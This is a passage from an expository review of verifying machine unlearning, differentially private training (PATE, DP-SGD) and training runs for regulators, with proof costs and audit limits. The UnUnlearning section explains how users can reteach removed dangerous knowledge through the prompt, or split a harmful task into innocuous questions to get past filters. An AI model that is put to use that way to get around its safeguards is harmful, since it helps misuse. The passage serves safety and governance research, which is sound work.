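Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, showed that under some regularity assumptions, the volume of data space that matches a given gradient to within a tolerance *t* shrinks at least as fast as *t*^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* counts certain directions in which the theorem gives no control. If *d* − *r* is 100, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2^50, or about a million billion. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests might flag. The result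 assumes that the data are reasonably spread out, so it is less reassuring for a dataset full of near-copies, where a convenient substitute may already be present.

These replies make a log much better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, especially if training produces exactly the same bits on every machine, as in Gensyn's OPEN-1B. But they don't let anyone verify removal from the finished model alone.

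### Proving that the unlearning algorithm ran

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022; revised 2025), which Papernot co-authored, takes up the proposal to verify the algorithm. The company and its users agree on a training algorithm and an unlearning algorithm. After every update, the company publishes commitments to its model and dataset, along with a short cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly.

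The company has to prove more than the deletion step, because it might have lied about the original training or might put Smith's record back a week later. So the proofs cover every update from the beginning, and the company keeps a list of deleted records that it can add to but can't remove anything from. Each new proof shows that no record on the list is in the current training set. Smith receives a separate proof that Smith's record is on the list. Neither the users nor an auditor needs to see the data or the model.

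Eisenhofer and colleagues tried this on 100 synthetic records with ten features each, training for three epochs. In the unlearning tests, they deleted ten records from a linear regression model.

| Computation | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Unlearning by subtracting stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
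| Unlearning by raising the error on deleted records | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

These models are tiny, and the largest real dataset in the experiments contained 3,324 numbers, whereas a single ImageNet photo contains about 150,000. The time needed grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. A different version of the proof system cuts checking to under a second, but producing a proof of training then takes about 34 minutes for the linear model. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest secure hardware as an alternative, which would require users to trust the manufacturer.

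The proof also doesn't show that the agreed algorithm removes a record's influence, only that the company ran it. Subtracting Smith's stored updates, for example, leaves the record's indirect effect on every later training step. The check on deleted records compares hashes, so it would miss a slightly altered copy of Smith's record entered under another name. The company could also keep using an old model unless it proves which model produces its predictions. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a later zero-knowledge framework, also addresses forgery and counts both exact and approximate substitutes as attacks.

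### Testing whether the algorithm works

Whether an unlearning algorithm removes data can partly be tested by experiment. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested several algorithms with a method adapted from audits of private training. They used a relaxed definition called certified unlearning, which uses the parameters ε and δ from differential privacy to limit how much more or less likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after a suitable form of retraining without the data.

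The auditor trains a model on a random half of a pool of candidate batches, together with the rest of the data, and runs the unlearning algorithm to remove that half. The auditor then guesses, from the resulting model alone, which candidates were used in training, and may skip the uncertain ones. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance. After repeating this many times, the auditor converts the success rate into a lower bound on ε.

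Two methods with mathematical guarantees, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, had very small lower bounds on ε. The lower bounds for the heuristic methods, which included training the model to do worse on the forgotten data and training it further on the remaining data, often exceeded 50. At ε = 50, an outcome could be more than a billion trillion times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the guarantee would be worthless.

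A high lower bound is strong evidence that a method fails, but a method with a low one may still fail, since a better auditor might guess more accurately. The evidence for model clipping and rewind-to-delete comes mainly from their mathematical guarantees, and the formal analysis of rewind-to-delete covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step. The audit also requires repeated training runs and knowledge of the starting parameters and data order. It tests a method but doesn't show whether a particular company used it on Smith's record, which Eisenhofer and colleagues' proofs address.

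### Removing knowledge from language models

Developers have also proposed unlearning as a safety measure, to stop language models from helping with tasks such as weapons development. Here, unlike with Smith's request, the developer wants to remove an ability and may not know which training examples produced it.

In *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), Papernot and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that even perfect unlearning can fail to stop a language model from using the removed knowledge, because the model can pick up a new concept or task from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from a model that still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would make the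 model worse at discussing zebras. Dangerous knowledge can be reintroduced in the same way, because it often rests on ordinary science that the developer wants the model to keep.

At best, exact unlearning produces a model that never saw the forbidden material, and someone could still reteach that model in this way. So a developer could prove that it had removed every relevant document without showing that the model can't do the forbidden task.

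The argument is conceptual, and its importance depends on what the user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one sentence. Someone who has to paste in a long technical manual already has much of the knowledge that the developer wanted to withhold, although the model could still help them apply it. Unlearning may therefore make misuse harder even if it can't prevent it.

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They don't expect filters to be reliable either, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless.

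## Private training with cryptographic proof, and what regulators could check

Differential privacy limits how much any record can influence a model, whereas unlearning deals with a record that has already influenced it. A developer who wants differential privacy therefore has to train with a suitable algorithm from the start. Papernot helped invent one such algorithm, PATE. Other researchers introduced the standard one, differentially private SGD, but Papernot and his colleagues have worked on how to prove that a developer ran it.

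### PATE: teachers that vote

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). Its design resembles SISA's shards. Suppose the hospital now has thousands of records and wants to predict whether a stay will be short or long. It splits the records into 100 separate groups and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. Smith's record can then affect only one teacher.

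The teachers vote on unlabeled public records. The hospital adds random noise to each vote count and releases only the label with the higher noisy count. A new model, the student, learns from these labels and is the only model the hospital publishes. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that the teachers have to stay private because their parameters could reveal their training data.

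The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/γ votes, and each answer has a privacy loss of at most ε = 2γ. With γ = 0.05, the scale is 20 votes and the privacy loss is at most 0.1. If 90 teachers vote "short" and 10 vote "long", and the noise is −12 and +25, the totals become 78 and 35 and the label is "short". Noise reverses a 90–10 vote about 2.7% of the time. If a change to Smith's record flipped one teacher's vote, the count would be 89–11 and noise would reverse it about 3.0% of the time. The second probability is 1.09 times the first, within the factor of 1.11 that ε = 0.1 allows.

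The privacy loss adds up over many answers. A standard formula gives ε = 5.80 with δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 answers at this noise level. But the formula assumes the worst case, and a lopsided vote reveals much less. In the example, the probability of the label "short" only moves from 97.3% to 97.0%. By taking the strength of agreement into account, Papernot and colleagues reduced ε to 2.04 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 98.00% accuracy. Differentially private SGD had achieved 97% on MNIST at ε = 8. On SVHN, the house-number photos, Papernot's team reached 90.66% at ε = 8.19.

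Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values, and had the teachers give no answer when they disagreed. Disputed votes weaken the privacy guarantee most and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves both privacy and accuracy. These changes brought ε below 1.0 on a task with 150 classes of characters. An ε calculated from the actual votes depends on the private data, so publishing it can leak information. The researchers therefore added noise to the reported ε as well.

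PATE works with any kind of teacher, but it needs suitable public data and enough private data to train many separate models. SISA also trains separate models, and its accuracy on ImageNet suffered because each had too little data.

### Differentially private SGD

Differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, builds privacy protection into every training step. Song and colleagues proposed a version in 2013, and Abadi, Chu and colleagues adapted it to deep networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). The developer clips, or shrinks, any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

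In the hospital's second step, Chen's gradient was −11.4 and Smith's was −2.6. With a limit of 3, Chen's becomes −3 and Smith's stays the same, so the sum is −5.6. If the noise is 1.2, the sum becomes −4.4 and the average −2.2, and *w* rises from 0.4 to 0.62 instead of 1.1. Swapping Smith's record for any other can now change the sum by at most 6, so the hospital can work out how much noise it needs to hide the difference. Picking each batch at random strengthens the privacy guarantee, since most steps don't use Smith's record, but every additional step weakens it.

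Training with differential privacy makes a model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Google said it was about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is weaker for someone whose details appear in many sequences.

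### Checking a claimed ε

VaultGemma's ε is an upper bound that its developers calculated from the settings of the training run. It holds only if the code did what they described. In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi, Tan, Papernot and colleagues (2024) point out that mistakes in private training code are easy to make and hard to detect. A developer may also cheat, because less noise usually means a better model.

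An outside auditor can test the claim with an attack, which involves using the algorithm to train many models, some with a chosen record and some without it, and then trying to tell them apart. If the auditor guesses that the record was used for 60% of the models trained with it and 20% of those trained without it, then ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, ignoring δ and sampling error. This is only a lower bound, as in the audits of unlearning, so it can refute a claim that ε is 0.5 but can't confirm a claim that ε is 2.

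The gap between the lower bound and the theoretical upper bound depends on what the auditor can see. In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Papernot and colleagues gave attackers different levels of access and found that only very powerful ones came close to the upper bound. Such audits can require millions of training runs. In a later audit that Shamsabadi and colleagues cite, the lower bound was 1.6 and the upper bound was 8. An auditor who finds such a gap can't tell whether the model is more private than its developer promised or the attack was too weak.

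*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, including Papernot, 2025) proved a stronger limitation. A dishonest training service could reveal the data to holders of a secret digital key while keeping it private from everyone else. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no auditor who only submits datasets and inspects the resulting models could detect this.

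### A certificate produced during training

Confidential-DPproof replaces such audits with a zero-knowledge proof about the training itself. The prover announces ε and δ, and agrees with the verifier on the clipping limit, noise level, batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The prover then commits to the training data.

The prover and verifier create the random seed for the noise together. If the prover controlled the seed, it could repeat the training and keep the run with the most convenient noise, and if the verifier knew the seed, it could subtract the noise and learn about the data. The prover first commits to a secret random number, and the verifier replies with another. The prover then combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The prover can't control the result because it committed before seeing the verifier's number, and the verifier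 doesn't know the seed because it never sees the prover's number.

Finally, the prover trains the model and proves that it used this seed, clipped every gradient, added the right noise and took the agreed number of steps. The verifier learns that the prover ran the agreed algorithm on the committed data, and can calculate ε from the settings. It doesn't see the data, the checkpoints or the finished model.

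| Dataset | Running time | Accuracy | Certified ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |
| MNIST | about 100 hours | 98% | 0.74 |

These guarantees are strong, but the model is very small. Shamsabadi and colleagues trained only a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, on features that a fixed procedure had already extracted from the images. For CIFAR-10, that procedure was a network trained on ImageNet, so the certified privacy guarantee doesn't cover people whose photos are in ImageNet. Even with such a small model, 100 hours was enough for only 225 training steps on CIFAR-10 and 55 on MNIST.

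The algorithm they proved also doesn't quite match the formula they used for ε. Their code shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, whereas the formula assumes each record has an independent chance of entering each batch. They acknowledged this and said switching to the correct sampling would add negligible overhead. Without that change, the stated ε doesn't strictly follow from the proof.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that the verifier has to stay online throughout and ends up with no proof to pass on. This is a practical drawback for regulators, because a second regulator who didn't trust the first would have to take part in another run. The scheme in *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) produces a proof of about 4 kilobytes that anyone can check in a few milliseconds. But the prover derives the seed without a verifier's help, so under the scheme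 as described, a prover might be able to try many secret numbers in private and publish the one that gives the most favourable noise. It would be safer to draw part of the seed from a trusted public source of randomness after the prover has committed.

### The cost of proving training

Training chips are fast because they do approximate arithmetic on short numbers. Zero-knowledge proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime and must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

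Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves that ordinary training steps were done correctly. VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) do the same for low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes a large model and trains a small add-on. The times below come from different hardware and settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
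|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |
| VeriDP | 20 steps of DP-SGD | Image classifier, 11 million parameters | 86 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Language model with a small add-on | 17 to 31 seconds |
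| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

VeriDP's 20 steps covered only 640 images, on a single processor core. At that rate, one pass through CIFAR-10 would take nearly five days. With VeriLoRA, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take two to four weeks on one processor. That is slow, but a company adapting a model to medical records could conceivably do it.

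Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's proving time at about a thousand times that of the fine-tuning step. If the same ratio held for training a large model from scratch, proving a three-month run would take about 250 years on the same hardware.

The method in the last row of the table avoids this overhead by leaving out the training. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. Their times are sums of separately measured components. The method could help a regulator check a claim about performance, but despite the name "proof of training", it proves nothing about which data or algorithm produced the model.

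### Should the algorithm be designed for the proof?

Papernot proposes reducing the computation that proofs require by changing the algorithm the developer runs. In his talk at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he drew on his work on unlearning to argue that researchers should design learning algorithms and cryptographic protocols together, so that companies, regulators and countries can verify models at the scale that stable governance requires. DP-SGD, which was not designed this way, requires the prover to prove every step because its privacy depends on every step.

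Bell and colleagues offer the best evidence for this argument. They consider convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also the global minimum. Checking that a model has reached that minimum is much easier than repeating the training. The hospital's total error is lowest at *w* = 1.73, slightly below the value where its SGD settles. At 1.73, the four patients' gradients are about −0.27, 0.93, 0.60 and −1.27, which sum to roughly zero. A verifier can confirm the minimum by computing these four gradients, however many steps the hospital took.

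Their algorithm solves a series of such problems, each on a different part of the data. A penalty for moving far from the previous solution limits how much one person's data can shift the next one, and the algorithm adds noise after each stage. The prover only has to show that each solution was close enough to the minimum and that the noise was correct, which takes one gradient per record in total. The same idea can also certify a form of approximate unlearning.

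On a dataset the size of MNIST, certification took about 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof. The number of gradients to check fell by a factor of only 3.8, from about 225,000 to 60,000. Much of the speedup may come from different hardware and from a model that only had to distinguish zeros from other digits. The paper's claim that verification takes less work than training refers to the number of gradients, not the time. Ordinary training took under 20 seconds on a graphics processor, so certification still took hundreds of times longer.

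The argument is right about the direction, but so far it has worked only for small or restricted problems. Neural networks aren't convex, so Bell and colleagues' shortcut applies at most to a network's last layer. They also expect their method to be impractical for very large datasets. Other projects have made proofs easier by simplifying the training. Confidential-DPproof used ready-made features, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that training only an add-on makes the proof about ten times smaller. None of this yet helps a regulator who wants to know how a company trained a leading model from scratch.

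Proofs that took less computation would still not show whether the committed data are the real data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, including Papernot, found that a developer who manipulates the data before committing to them can obtain a valid certificate for a model that is much less private than it appears. They suggest that each person could sign their own record with a digital key, so that the developer could prove where every record came from. Patients would need keys, and nobody has yet shown an efficient and provably secure way to do this. For now, a regulator would have to inspect how the hospital collects its records.

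### From training logs to treaties

Proof-of-learning led fairly directly to proposals for governing large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce rules on such runs. AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training log that accounted for them. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could train on undeclared hardware.

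In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests that a verifier could use to check a developer's log of the data used in training. One test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. If the model shows no such improvement on examples the log lists as recent, the verifier has reason to suspect the log. The tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, though new attacks might evade them.

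*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and measures involving people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one fails, the others may still catch a violation. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Papernot's Schmidt Sciences project on verifiable treaties has the same broad goal but relies more on cryptography.

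The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and publish a summary of the content they used, but it doesn't require a cryptographic proof. Google published VaultGemma's ε without a certificate that would let outsiders confirm it. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes proofs of training as a field only beginning to produce prototypes. A regulator couldn't reasonably demand a proof of training for a leading model at a thousandfold overhead.

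Regulators can answer many of their likely questions by simpler means. Suppose a treaty limits the computation in a training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is three times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors can estimate this total from the number of chips and the electricity bill, without seeing the model or the data.

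Inspectors who need to know what the chips were doing could re-run part of the training inside the developer's secure facility. Re-running 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the original computation, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of the same steps might take ten times as much computation as the entire training run. The inspectors would have to see the data or trust the machine that handled it, and they would probably miss an alteration to only a few steps. But they could also interview staff and look for undeclared computers, which a proof about a declared run can't reveal.

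Cryptographic proof makes most sense when the verifier must not see the data and the computation is small. A hospital fine-tuning a model on patient records meets both conditions. A regulator could start with such cases, accepting a certificate instead of inspecting the training, while still checking where the records came from.
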